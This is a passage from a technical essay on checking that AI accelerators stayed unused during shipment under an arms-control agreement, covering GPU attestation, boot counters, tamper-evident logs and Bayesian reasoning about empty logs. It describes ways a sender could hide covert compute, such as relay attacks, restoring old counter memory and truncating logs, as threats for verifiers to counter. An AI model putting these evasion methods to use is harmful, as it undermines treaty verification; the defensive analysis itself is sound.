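Requiring every GPU to stay in confidential-computing mode would not help to prove dormancy. The mode lets an authorized user run anything, and by the B200 figures it would lengthen a five-day training run by a little over half a day. The mode would also make the run harder to notice. Its designers wanted to hide a customer's workload from the server's operator, and an inspector who connects to the GPU from outside is in much the same position. Nertney explains that the full mode disables the GPU's performance counters, because someone could use them to infer what the device is doing. It also limits the information available through the management controller to the general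 health of the card.

To measure how much confidential mode hides, Gu and colleagues read all 16 megabytes of the H100's control-register space, four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94 percent in ordinary mode to 0.02 percent, or 1,042 fields, in confidential mode. No public documentation explains what most of these registers do, and Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to say why the 1,042 remain visible. One of them might conceivably reflect past use, but a register reading can't replace a signed claim, and inspectors could not rely on one without knowing what the register does and whether its value survives a loss of power.

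Nertney's white paper says that hardware attestation lets a customer be confident that nobody meaningfully modified the hardware during shipping without leaving detectable evidence. Customers need that assurance before they load private data onto a new GPU, but a treaty inspector has to worry about a GPU that has done five days of work and comes out of the crate unmodified.

### Blackwell and Rubin

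NVIDIA's later chips do not close the gap. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, which covers the generation that includes the B200, describes the attestation process and the structure and content of the claims as identical to Hopper's. However, the written definition of the claim that checks the GPU's architecture still reads as if only Hopper and its predecessor, Ampere, could pass. An agreement that relied on the written definitions would need them to be more precise.

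Blackwell's improvements concern data in transit. Asad and Grunseid say Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs, which the H100 did not do. Gu and colleagues also expect it to support Trusted I/O, a set of standards that lets a GPU read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly instead of through an encrypted staging area. Neither feature records the GPU's past use.

The current generation is Rubin. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, 72 GPUs and 36 processors form one security domain the size of a rack, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Customers can also use confidential-computing mode on a dedicated machine without virtual machines. NVIDIA's newest NVLink switch and several of its network devices also sign measurements of their hardware and firmware, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. More devices in a shipment could then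 attest to their present state, which would help expose a swapped network card but would not show whether the equipment had been used.

In a June 2026 talk, two NVIDIA engineers listed the problems the company finds difficult, including how to bind separate components into one trusted system so as to prevent relay and substitution attacks (Nertney and Gilson, 2026). In a relay attack, the chip in front of the verifier passes the challenge to a genuine chip somewhere else, which signs the answer. On the receiving dock, this would let a sender present a dummy with valid signatures while the real accelerator kept working in another building. A simple defence is to test each GPU in the inspectors' own server, with no network connection, but this becomes awkward for a rack of 72.

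The same talk covered "fleet intelligence" and out-of-band attestation, which reaches a device through a side channel such as the management controller. These could make it easier to check many GPUs often, which would shorten the time in which a GPU could be misused unnoticed. They need a connection, though, and GPUs on a truck have none unless the parties provide it.

### AMD, Google and Huawei

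AMD's newest data-center accelerator, the Instinct MI455X, has a root of trust in the chip and supports SPDM, an industry standard that devices use to identify themselves and report measurements. NVIDIA's GPUs use the same standard. AMD says this is meant to assure customers about the supply chain and prevent the use of untrusted firmware. The chip also supports a trusted execution environment, AMD's counterpart to confidential-computing mode, and can encrypt traffic between GPUs. AMD advertises attestation of each device in its Helios rack, which joins up to 72 of these chips.

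| Accelerator | Signed report from the device | Confidential mode | Record of past use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (Hopper) | yes, with a published claims list | optional; changes at a reset | none in the claims list |
| NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | yes, by the same process | optional; adds encrypted links between GPUs | none; same claims as the H100 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | yes, extended to a whole rack | third generation | NVIDIA advertises none |
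| AMD Instinct MI455X | yes, through SPDM | trusted execution environment | none among the security features AMD describes |

The last two rows are based on product descriptions, which are weaker evidence than a list of fields. Either design could have a boot counter that the marketing documents don't mention. But AMD and NVIDIA both present attestation as a way to check what a device is and what it is running, so an inspectorate should assume the same limits until it sees a field list that includes a boot counter.

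Less information is available on attestation for Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. The attestation scheme in Google's data centers could in principle cover what booted on a card that carries a TPU, as it does for a plug-in network card. But the scheme serves Google's own purposes, and an outside verifier would need a way to request and check the reports without going through Google.

An agreement that includes China would have to cover Huawei's Ascend chips, and NVIDIA's certificates and reference files can't be used to verify them. Huawei would have to supply a root certificate, reference values for its firmware and a precise list of the signed fields, and the other side would have to decide whether to trust this material. Without it, inspectors would have to rely on serial numbers, seals and whatever other evidence the parties had agreed on.

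## Why is a missing log entry weak evidence that a chip did not run?

Imagine a future accelerator that keeps the record today's GPUs lack, a list of its own boots. The inspectors open the crate, read the list from every chip and find no entry between dispatch and receipt. The sender says this settles the matter: no entry, so no boot. Written out in full, the argument has three lines:

1. If a chip had booted in transit, its log would now contain an entry for that boot.
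2. The log contains no such entry.
3. So the chip did not boot.

The argument that a chip did not run because its log has no entry rests on two premises. The first is that any boot would appear in the log the inspectors read, and the second is that no boot appears there. The conclusion follows from these premises, and the inspectors can check the second by reading the log. The first, which the sender of the log left unstated, assumes both that a boot would have produced an entry and that the entry would have survived until the inspectors read it. An empty log supports neither assumption.

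### When a missing record does count

Courts have long had to decide when a missing record shows that something did not happen. *United States v. De Georgia* (1969), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, concerned a 1968 Mustang found in Arizona. De Georgia had confessed to stealing it from a Hertz lot in New York, but the conviction needed other evidence that the car was stolen. Hertz's security manager testified that a customer had returned the car on June 30 and that the company's computer held no record of a later rental. The court accepted this evidence because the system was "designed to note every transaction of a particular kind". It observed that the alternative was to call every employee who might have rented out the car to testify from memory.

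*Rule 803* of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the conditions under which US federal courts can admit a missing record as evidence that something did not happen. Someone must have regularly kept records of that kind, and the opponent must not have shown that the source or the circumstances are untrustworthy. Historians have a similar rule for documents that don't mention an event. According to *Revisiting the Argument from Silence*, the event must be one that the document's author could not have overlooked.

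Hertz met these conditions partly because it made its money from rentals and so had every reason to record them. A sender who had secretly used the chips would want the log to stay empty. In the Mustang case, Judge Ely warned that the party relying on a machine's records should have to prove that the machine and the people entering its data worked accurately, and that the other side should not have to find the fault. By that rule, the sender of the pallet would have to show that the recorder works before an empty log counts for much.

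### Where an entry can go missing

Four things have to happen before the inspectors see an entry. The recorder has to observe the boot and write the entry, the entry has to survive, and the inspectors have to receive it. Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, list much the same points of failure for audits of automated actions, and they caution that a missing record does not reveal which of them is to blame. For a shipment of chips, the failures look like this:

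- The recorder never observed the boot. It may have been switched off, or it may have belonged to another machine, like the TPMs in servers that the sender kept.
- The recorder wrote nothing. The chip may have run in a mode that leaves no record, as an H100 does when nobody asks it for a report.
- The entry did not survive. A full memory may have overwritten it, the power may have failed before the recorder saved it, or someone may have wiped the log.
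- The inspectors never received the entry. The sender may have handed over an old copy of the log, or one without its latest lines.

Several of these can happen with no cheating at all, through a flat battery or a firmware bug.

The chance that an entry reaches the inspectors is the product of the four steps, where each factor assumes that the steps before it succeeded:

```
P(entry seen | ran) = P(observed) × P(written) × P(survived) × P(received)
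```

The bar means "given that". If each of the four steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the product is about 66 percent, so about one covert run in three leaves no entry. Reducing that to one in fifty requires each step to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time. Even if three steps never fail, nine covert runs in ten leave no entry when the fourth succeeds only one time in ten.

Any estimate of how often a recorder misses a boot has to account for operators who are trying to avoid an entry. A manufacturer might find that a recorder catches 999 of 1,000 ordinary boots, but the same recorder might miss nearly every covert boot, because an operator hiding one would not start the chip in the ordinary way.

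### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if no entry is missing. Signatures protect integrity well. Suppose an accelerator signs every entry and includes in each one the hash of the entry before it. Editing entry 40 would invalidate its signature, and deleting it would leave entry 41 with a hash that matches nothing in the log.

If a log has 57 entries and someone removes the last two, the other 55 still form a valid chain with valid signatures. The accelerator signed entry 55 before the later entries existed, so nothing in it can depend on them. The entries that matter in a dormancy check are always among the latest.

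In *Fides* (2020), a design for storing data on untrusted servers, all the servers jointly sign each block of the log, and each block contains the hash of the previous one. Dishonest servers cannot change or reorder the blocks unless every server joins in, but they can leave off the last few. An auditor catches this by collecting the log from all the servers, because at least one honest server still has the full version. An accelerator in a crate has no second copy of its log to compare unless the agreement provides for one. Some logging systems don't need honest copies to detect a shortened log. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes one, with a formal proof that an audit will detect the missing entries.

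Such designs can protect only entries that the recorder wrote. Wu and Zhang point out that a verifier who authenticates every available record still can't justify calling the account complete without a justified list of the records that were due. In their example, when software sends a request to disable an account, a final report is due by a set time, so an auditor who knows about the request can notice that the report is missing. The inspectors on the dock have no such list, because the number of boot entries due is the number of times the chip booted, which is what they are trying to find out. Wu and Zhang therefore rule out inferring from a missing record that the event never occurred.

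Nuclear inspectors draw a similar distinction between what a state has declared and what it may have left out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, describes questioning Iran about the "correctness and completeness" of its declarations (IAEA, 2025). For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that grant it the widest access. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI agreements in the same way, treating the accuracy of a declared workload and the absence of major undeclared workloads as separate goals.

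### How far an empty log should move an inspector

Inspectors can put a number on the strength of an empty log by asking how often they would see one in each of two cases, a dormant chip and a chip that somebody secretly ran. The ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio:

```
likelihood ratio = P(no entry | dormant) / P(no entry | ran)
```

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the empty log is not evidence either way, and a higher ratio means it is evidence of dormancy. Multiplying the odds of dormancy before checking the log by this ratio gives the odds after checking it.

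Here is an example with made-up figures. Before they read the log, the inspectors think dormancy is 19 times as likely as covert use, which puts the chance of covert use at 5 percent. A dormant chip has an empty log 99 percent of the time, and the other 1 percent allows for faults that create a false entry. The recorder is easy to get around, so 90 percent of covert runs leave no entry either:

```
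19 × 0.99 / 0.90 = 20.9
```

The odds of dormancy are now 20.9 to 1, and the chance of covert use is 1 in 21.9, or about 4.6 percent. The inspectors have learned almost nothing. If the recorder misses only 2 percent of covert runs, the sum comes out very differently:

```
19 × 0.99 / 0.02 = 940.5
```

The chance of covert use falls to about 0.1 percent. The two logs could be identical, both empty and validly signed. Only the quality of the recorder differs, and inspectors have to establish that by examining its design rather than the log.

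A rival government may begin with a much darker view of the sender. The same two recorders would affect its opinion as follows:

| Chance of covert use before reading the log | After an empty log, if 90% of covert runs leave no entry | After an empty log, if 2% do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (odds of 19 to 1 for dormancy) | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| 50% (even odds) | 47.6% | 2.0% |

A suspicious government stays suspicious if the recorder is poor, but with a good recorder both parties would probably accept the shipment, even though they would still disagree about the exact figure. The starting figure may also change during an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that acquiring chips outside an agreement, for example during transport, becomes easier as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

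The pallet has thirty-two accelerators, each with its own log, but thirty-two empty logs are only slightly stronger evidence than one. The recorders share the same flawed design, so a cheat with a way around one would use it on all of them. If the logs were independent evidence, the inspectors could apply the ratio of 1.1 thirty-two times, which would lower the chance of covert use from 5 percent to about 0.25 percent.

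### The slogan about absent evidence

A missing entry does not prove that a chip stayed dormant, but it is evidence of dormancy, despite the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. With the poor recorder, 10 percent of covert runs leave an entry, compared with 1 percent of dormant trips, so finding an entry would make covert use more likely. Not finding one must then make it less likely, even if only by the 0.4 percentage points above.

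A missing log entry is weak evidence that a chip did not boot, and a better recorder makes it stronger. An essay on Read the Sequences, a site that hosts Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on rationality, gives the example of a Fifth Column, a hidden network of saboteurs. A lack of sabotage makes such a network less likely but does not prove that there is none. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, defend some arguments from ignorance as legitimate reasoning and describe the textbook examples of the fallacy as weak rather than unsound. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, observes that researchers rely on absent evidence in astronomy, archaeology, biology and medicine.

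An empty log should not count against the sender, though some officials may treat it as a bad sign because a skilled cheat would leave one. It would be evidence of cheating only if dormant chips produced empty logs less often than secretly used chips, and no sensible recorder behaves that way. At most, a skilled cheat can make secretly used chips produce empty logs about as often as dormant ones, which makes the log worthless as evidence.

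### Mandatory recording

A missing log entry would be stronger evidence that a chip did not run if the chip could not boot without leaving one. Hardware can come close to this through mandatory recording, which prevents the chip's compute units from starting until the chip has stored a record of the start in memory that keeps its contents without power.

The log entry has to reach permanent memory before the compute units start. If the units started first, the power could fail before the entry was saved, leaving no record of the run. TPMs don't enforce this order, because a server can run without its TPM counting the start.

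A log entry can be missing because the device overwrote it. One example is the YubiHSM 2, a small hardware security module that stores secret keys and performs operations with them, though it does not train models. According to Yubico's *Logging and Logs*, it records commands, power-ons and reboots in memory that keeps its contents without power and has room for 62 entries. In the ordinary mode, new entries overwrite old ones when the log is full, so the device may have run a command that the log no longer lists.

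In a stricter mode called Force Audit, the device refuses further commands once the log is full, until someone retrieves the entries. It still lets users open a session, because they need one to retrieve the entries. The device can also power up with a full log. It counts the power-ups it had no room to log, and Yubico's *Get Log Entries* returns that count at the head of every log. An administrator can lock Force Audit on so that only a factory reset removes it, and the device writes a distinctive entry when it starts after a reset.

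A module that refuses to work when its log is full can interrupt its users. *Audit Logging General Advice and Recommendations*, from Thales, another maker of such modules, warns that normal commands fail with a "disk full" error when the module's memory runs out, and tells customers to archive and clear their logs routinely. Operators of an AI cluster would not want a training run to halt for that reason. For accelerators, though, the agreement would need a record only of each start, not each command. At Yubico's 32 bytes per entry, one megabyte holds more than 32,000 starts, or about ninety years of daily reboots.

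Mandatory recording ensures only that a chip's activity is observed and written to a log. Someone could still wipe the log or withhold its latest entries, so the agreement would also need a log that exposes missing entries. The rule has to apply in every mode the chip can run in, and the recorder has to sit on the accelerator itself, because accelerators shipped as loose boards would otherwise arrive without one. A laboratory that can open a chip and rework its circuits might still defeat all of these measures.

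Mandatory recording would also deter most people who might have used the chips covertly, and the few who went ahead would tend to be those with a way around the recorder. The 2 percent failure rate from the example could then be far too low. If covert use fell from one shipment in twenty to one in a hundred, but half of the remaining cheats could avoid leaving an entry, an empty log would leave a 0.5 percent chance of covert use, which is five times the earlier result but still a tenth of the original 5 percent.

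### A gap does not prove use

Once an agreement relies on logs, some shipments will arrive with a visible gap in the log, such as an unreadable memory, a broken chain or a jump in the numbering. Faults can cause these gaps as well as covert use, so a gap does not prove that somebody used the chips. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 shipments involve covert use. If half of those leave a gap, and faults cause one in 5 percent of the 1,900 honest shipments, inspectors will find 50 gaps from cheats and 95 from honest senders. A gap would then raise the chance of covert use from 5 percent to about 34 percent. That justifies an investigation, but inspectors who announced a violation each time would be wrong in about two cases out of three.

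The IAEA's handling of Iran is a useful model for wording such a finding. The agency stopped inspecting when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a year later it still had no access to the affected facilities. Its director general told the board that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the nuclear material there (IAEA, 2026). According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency could give no information on the current size or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, which it had last estimated at 9,874.9 kilograms. In January 2026 it wrote to Iran that, without reports and access, it would be unable to conclude that there had been no diversion, but it did not conclude that Iran had diverted anything.

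This wording is compatible with growing alarm. In November 2026, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described a confidential report on an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but had not let the IAEA inspect. The IAEA did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

Wu and Zhang's model likewise has three possible results: complete within its scope, incomplete, and unknown. Neither of the last two establishes what happened. An agreement on chips could similarly let inspectors report "dormancy not shown" as well as "dormant" or "used".

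A missing log entry would need to have a consequence for the sender, or a cheat would always prefer to destroy a log rather than leave an incriminating entry in it. Chip-hour accounting can provide that consequence without accusing the sender of cheating. After a gap, the journey's chip-hours stay on the sender's account until the sender produces other evidence.

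## How would a signed boot count be compared at dispatch and receipt?

A boot count is one stored number that rises by one each time the chip boots. As with the TPM's reset counter, an inspector needs a signed reading from dispatch and another from receipt, and subtracts the first from the second. NVIDIA's accelerators don't report a boot count, but a standard format for reporting one already exists.

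### Three claims about boots

In April 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force published RFC 9711, a common format for signed attestation reports. Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, define some twenty claims that a device can put in a report, and three of them describe its boots:

| Claim | What it contains |
|---|---|
| bootcount | the number of times the device has booted |
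| uptime | the number of seconds since the device last booted |
| bootseed | a value created at boot, which tells reports from different boot sessions apart |

A boot session is the time between one boot and the next restart or loss of power. The bootcount claim needs permanent memory, but the other two claims don't, because they describe only the current session.

Each claim can also describe a submodule, which is one part of a larger device. Submodules inherit nothing from that device, so each of the eight accelerators in a server has to report its own boot count. If an accelerator has its own signing key, the server can enclose the accelerator's signed report in the server's report. Lundblade and colleagues explain that this binds the two reports together. Otherwise an attacker could pair the server's report with a good one from another accelerator.

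The standard defines each claim but sets no minimum security level for any of them. A manufacturer could keep the boot count in a file that any administrator can edit and still conform to the format. A verifier therefore has to know how the manufacturer built the counter.

Claims are optional unless a profile, a narrower version of the standard for a particular use, requires them. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-center hardware, has written a profile for devices such as accelerators and hard drives. Its *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* requires only a nonce, the debug status, the profile's identifier and the measurements. Boot count, uptime and boot seed are in an optional group of claims that the profile describes as "typically non-verifiable" and useful mainly for information or audits.

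In ordinary attestation, a verifier can check a firmware hash against a reference value, but no manufacturer can publish the correct boot count for a particular chip on a particular day. The two-report method avoids this problem by using the signed reading at dispatch as the reference value for the reading at receipt. The Open Compute Project allows verifiers to use the optional claims in this way, but it also allows chip makers to leave them out.

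Newer work on GPUs has not added a boot count either. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) is a draft format for devices, such as GPUs, that a confidential virtual machine takes over. For current devices, its claims cover measurements, certificates, a signed challenge and a description of the device's interface. Much smaller hardware already uses boot seeds. Silicon Labs' *Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* lists a random 32-byte seed among the claims in the tokens its chips produce.

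Two governments could write their own dormancy profile without waiting for a new standard, because Lundblade and colleagues encourage people to derive their own profiles, which nobody has to register. The profile could require the device's permanent identifier and all three boot claims, and specify how the manufacturer must protect the counter. Getting chip makers to build the counter is harder than writing the profile.

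### From 412 to 413

Suppose the accelerators on the pallet do have a protected boot counter. At the sending site, the inspectors' computer sends a nonce to one of them while it is running in its server. The accelerator returns a signed report with its identifier, a boot count of 412, an uptime of 1,800 seconds and a boot seed, a long random value we can call A. The inspectors watch the server shut down and see someone unplug it. Then the sender packs it.

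Ten days later, at the receiving site, the inspectors find the server switched off. They watch its first boot, send a new nonce and read the count again. They expect 413, because theirs should be the only boot since dispatch:

```
unexplained boots = count at receipt − count at dispatch − boots the inspectors watched

413 − 412 − 1 = 0
415 − 412 − 1 = 2
```

A reading of 415 means the accelerator booted twice when the inspectors were not watching. The count does not show who started it, when, or how long it ran. A warehouse technician may have repeated a failed test, or someone may have cheated by running a job in two parts.

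A reading of 412 would be odder, because the inspectors have just watched a boot that should have raised the count. Either the counter is broken or somebody set it back during the journey. A reading below 412 would have the same possible explanations. In both cases the inspectors have no usable count for that chip, and they should treat its dormancy during the journey as unproven. The watched boot therefore also tests the counter, but only how it handles an ordinary boot.

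The new nonce at receipt prevents a cheat from replaying an old report. Booting the accelerator once in transit would raise the count to 413, and the accelerator would sign a genuine report with the number the inspectors expect at receipt. The cheat could save this report, use the accelerator as often as needed, and present the saved report at receipt, but the inspectors would reject it because it contains the wrong nonce.

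Both reports must come from the same chip, so the inspectors also compare identifiers. The standard has two kinds, a permanent ueid and a sueid that may change at events such as a sale or a factory reset. A shipment may itself be a sale, so a profile for dormancy should rely on the ueid.

The parties also have to agree on what counts as a boot, which the standard leaves open. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* documents an open-source root of trust whose start-up code has separate routines for a cold boot, a firmware update and a warm reset, which restarts a chip without cutting its power. If a warm reset set uptime back to zero but did not raise the count, a cheat could use one to make a long session look like a new one. Anything that restarts uptime should therefore also raise the count.

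Under this rule, an ordinary server start may raise the count by more than one, because it may reset an accelerator more than once. Before the pallet leaves, the inspectors can restart the server a few times and note how far the count rises each time. If it rises by two, they should expect 414 at receipt.

With this method, inspectors need to be present only at dispatch and receipt, not during the ten days between. Once they have seen the power go off, any later start raises the count, no matter who does it or where.

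### How uptime and the boot seed help

The boot count alone can mislead if the accelerator is already running when the inspectors read the count. Here is what the three claims would show after five journeys. In the two cases where the accelerator arrives switched on, the inspectors take the reading without restarting it.

| What happened in transit | Boot count at receipt | Uptime at receipt | Boot seed at receipt |
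|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the accelerator was off throughout | 413 | a few minutes | new |
| Someone booted it on day two and switched it off on day seven | 414 | a few minutes | new |
| Someone booted it on day two and it was still running on arrival | 413 | about eight days | new |
| Nobody switched it off at dispatch and it was still running on arrival | 412 | ten days more than at dispatch | A |
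| Nobody switched it off at dispatch, and it ran until day nine | 413 | a few minutes | new |

In the third case the count is what the inspectors expected. If the staff at the receiving site say they switched the server on that morning, the count fits their account, but the uptime is about 691,000 seconds when it should be a few thousand. The staff could restart the accelerator before the inspectors arrive, which would reset the uptime to zero but raise the count to 414. A cheat can therefore hide a session that runs up to arrival from either the count or the uptime, but not from both.

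Uptime covers only the latest session, so it doesn't help in the second case. The run from day two to day seven ended when someone cut the power, and uptime restarted from zero with the inspectors' own boot, so only the boot count reveals that run.

The boot seed is mainly a check on the counter, because the chip makes a new random seed at every boot. Suppose customs officers took a signed report during the journey with a count of 413 and seed B, and inspectors at receipt read 413 with seed C. Two different sessions have the same count, so either the counter failed to rise or somebody wound it back. Restoring old memory contents would not bring back the old seed. The Open Compute Project asks for seeds of 32 to 64 bytes, which is long enough to make an accidental match practically impossible.

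Seeds become useful when there are several reports to compare, for example if a shipment passes through inspections on the way. They cannot show how many sessions came between two reports, because each seed is unrelated to the last. A covert session also leaves no seed if nobody requests a report during it.

Sending these values to a foreign inspectorate gives up a little privacy. Lundblade and colleagues caution that a boot seed identifies a device during a single session, and that a permanent identifier lets anyone who collects reports recognize the device again. Under a treaty that registers every chip, inspectors need to recognize each chip anyway. A sender might worry more that successive boot counts show how often a cluster restarts.

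### The chip nobody switched off

The last row of the table is identical to the first. The accelerator ran for nine days, but its report at receipt looks the same as that of one that never ran.

A correct boot count can miss work done after dispatch if the inspectors take their report at dispatch and leave before the shutdown. The session that did the work, number 412, had started before dispatch, so it did not add a boot after the report.

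A chip cannot sign a statement that it is off, so the inspectors have to see the power-off themselves, in person or on camera, straight after the signed reading. They should also see someone unplug the server, since one that looks off after a press of the power button may only be asleep.

The verifier has to treat any delay between the reading and the power-off as time when the accelerators may have been working. An hour's delay for the pallet's thirty-two accelerators is only 32 chip-hours, which an inspectorate could add to the sender's account. If nobody watches the power-off, the verifier has to treat the whole journey as time when they may have been working.

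The reverse problem can occur on arrival, when the receiving site starts the servers before the inspectors come. If nobody has restarted the accelerator since, its uptime gives the length of that session, so the inspectors can tell whether it began before or after the truck arrived. They still could not tell what the site had used the accelerators for in the meantime.

### Five seconds or nine days

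A count of 414 means the accelerator booted once while nobody was watching. The count would be the same whether it then ran a self-test for five seconds or trained a model for nine days.

To tell these apart, the chip would have to record how much work it did. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a component for this purpose called a secure meter. AI chips already have performance counters for operations such as arithmetic and memory transfers, which engineers use to find out why a program is slow. Users can reset those counters, but they couldn't reset a secure meter.

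Such a meter would not need to be precise. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, according to Scher and colleagues' figures, so a five-second test would add about 5 × 10^15 to the reading and a nine-day run about 8 × 10^20, some 150,000 times as much. The Open Compute Project's profile has room for the reading, because it lets a manufacturer add up to five claims of its own, each up to about 100 bytes long.

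A meter reading is harder to save than a boot count because it changes constantly and, like the TPM's Clock, can be written to permanent memory only now and then. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving it perhaps once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the latest value if someone cuts the power.

They also describe a cheaper arrangement, adding a fixed amount to the stored number at every boot. If a chip saves its meter once an hour and adds an hour's worth of work at each start, the meter can only overstate what the chip did. The five-second test would then be recorded as an hour of work, still far less than nine days.

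A meter would also cover a chip that was never switched off, because it would record the work no matter when the session began. It is the better instrument, but it needs more new hardware than a boot count does. It could also be fooled in other ways, for instance if someone interferes with the signals it measures.

O'Gara and colleagues consider real-time clocks, which keep the actual date rather than the time since the last boot. If the chip stored the date with each boot, inspectors could check whether an extra boot took place on the day of the customs inspection that supposedly caused it. The clock would need a battery for the whole journey, since it has to keep running while the chip is off.

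### A counter that someone can wind back

The comparison works only if every boot raises the count and nobody can lower the stored number.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the same problem in a design for chips that work only with a license from a regulator. The chip has to keep a record of which licenses it has already used, or its owner could reuse one license forever. Ordinary flash memory is easy to rewrite from outside. Signing the record stops anyone from editing it, but not from restoring an older copy with a valid signature.

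Someone could hide boots by restoring an old copy of the memory that stores the boot count. For example, the count might be 412 at dispatch, when they copy the memory. The accelerator then boots three times in transit, raising the count to 415. They restore the copy before delivery, so when inspectors boot the accelerator, it reads 412, adds one and signs 413. The signature is valid and the nonce is new, but the count should be 416.

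Petrie's preferred remedy is storage that can physically change in only one direction, such as tiny fuses that a chip can burn but not repair. Many chips use this kind of storage to remember the oldest firmware version they may run, so that nobody can reinstall a version with a known flaw. However, Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits, while an accelerator that boots once a day would need about 1,100 over three years at one fuse per boot. For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues think that counting with fuses is practical only for rare events. For more frequent events, they suggest flash memory inside a protected enclosure with a filtered power supply, to prevent an attacker from reaching the memory or corrupting it by disturbing the current.

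Existing accelerators may already have part of what a boot counter needs. NVIDIA's product literature describes protection against old firmware on the H100, and Petrie infers that the chip must have secure permanent memory to store the minimum version number. It is unclear how much of that memory is free. If there is enough, NVIDIA might be able to add a boot counter to H100s it has already sold by updating their firmware. Petrie estimates that a firmware version of the licensing scheme, a much larger job than counting boots, would take about six months to develop.

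Petrie proposes that a chip with no secure memory generate a random value at every boot and perform no computation until the regulator has signed that value. The regulator would then hold the list of boots, so an attacker would gain nothing by rewriting the chip's memory. The drawback is that every boot would depend on a response from the regulator.

### Innocent boots

Many people along the route have a legitimate reason to switch on a server. A customs officer may want to check that it matches the paperwork, a repairer may test a board that came loose, and a buyer may try out the goods before paying. With the alleged Super Micro replicas in mind, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check physically that equipment works, and they recommend attestation of a powered-on chip as the stronger way to confirm a serial number. If export-control officers follow this advice partway through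 a journey, they add a boot to the count of every chip they check.

The parties can deal with such boots by having people declare them. A useful declaration would name the chip, the place, the time and the reason, and would include a signed report from the session itself. Suppose a customs post checks one of the accelerators on day three. The inspectorate sends a nonce over the internet, and the accelerator answers with a count of 413 and a seed B. The officers then watch the power go off, as the inspectors did at dispatch. The expected count at receipt is now 414:

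| Event | Boot count | Boot seed | Who watched the power-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | 412 | A | inspectors |
| Customs check, day three | 413 | B | customs officers |
| Receipt, day ten | 414 | C | not needed |

A paper declaration alone is weaker. It may explain why there was a boot, but it doesn't show how long the session lasted, so a sender could arrange a real customs check and keep the accelerator running for a week afterwards. Like the inspectors, the customs officers therefore have to stay for the power-off, and the verifier has to trust them to do so.

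Technical faults will also produce odd readings. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* documents an H100 error counter that showed 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. The cause was a miscalculation, and a driver update fixed it. That counter did not track boots, but an inspector who sees a similarly absurd boot count should consider a software fault before suspecting the sender.

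The chip may sometimes be unable to provide a reading. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v1.0* says that the firmware disables attestation if it finds that a reset interrupted an operation, because the chip's internal state may be corrupt. A badly timed reset on the receiving dock could therefore leave an honest sender without a report. The inspectors would probably have to restart the accelerator and add another watched boot to their total.

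Other accelerators will arrive dead. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing center, whose operators replaced about 0.45 percent of them per year. At that rate, about one of 10,000 chips in a shipment would fail in ten days, though transport by truck may damage chips more than data center use does. Inspectors can't read a dead chip's boot count, and a cheater might break a chip on purpose, so inspectors should keep and examine any that arrive dead. One or two such cases per large shipment would be manageable.

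Extra boots could be a larger burden. If 1 percent of 10,000 chips arrive with a count that is one too high, inspectors have 100 cases to resolve. A computer can clear the other 9,900 by subtraction as the reports come in, but for each of the 100, a person has to find the declaration, call the warehouse or look at the repair record. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspection reports list every discrepancy with the explanation offered and a recommendation on whether to follow up, and the same format would work here.

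A tolerance that ignored differences below 1 percent could miss a significant amount of computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100 H100s working for nine days could perform nearly 8 × 10^22 operations, almost eight times the level at which their draft treaty requires approval for a training run. A sender who knew about the tolerance could plan to stay within it.

A better way to save effort is to first check how the extra boots are distributed. Training a model across many chips requires them to run at the same time in the same place. If the 100 cases come from 100 different trucks, customs checks and loose boards are a likely explanation, and the chips could hardly have worked together. If all 100 came in one truck and each has a boot count of 414, the inspectors should begin with that truck.

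## How can a log show that no entry is missing?

The inspectors can tell from a boot count of 414 that someone booted the accelerator once unobserved. A log with an entry for each boot could also record the time, the length of the session and the amount of work done, so the inspectors could match the extra boot to a declared customs check or find that no declaration fits. But the log arrives with the shipment, and a sender who had used the chips would want to remove any entry that proves it. Even if the chip records every boot, the inspectors need to know that they received every entry.

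### Numbered entries in a chain

A log can start with numbered entries, each linked to the one before by a hash:

```
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || i || e_i)
```

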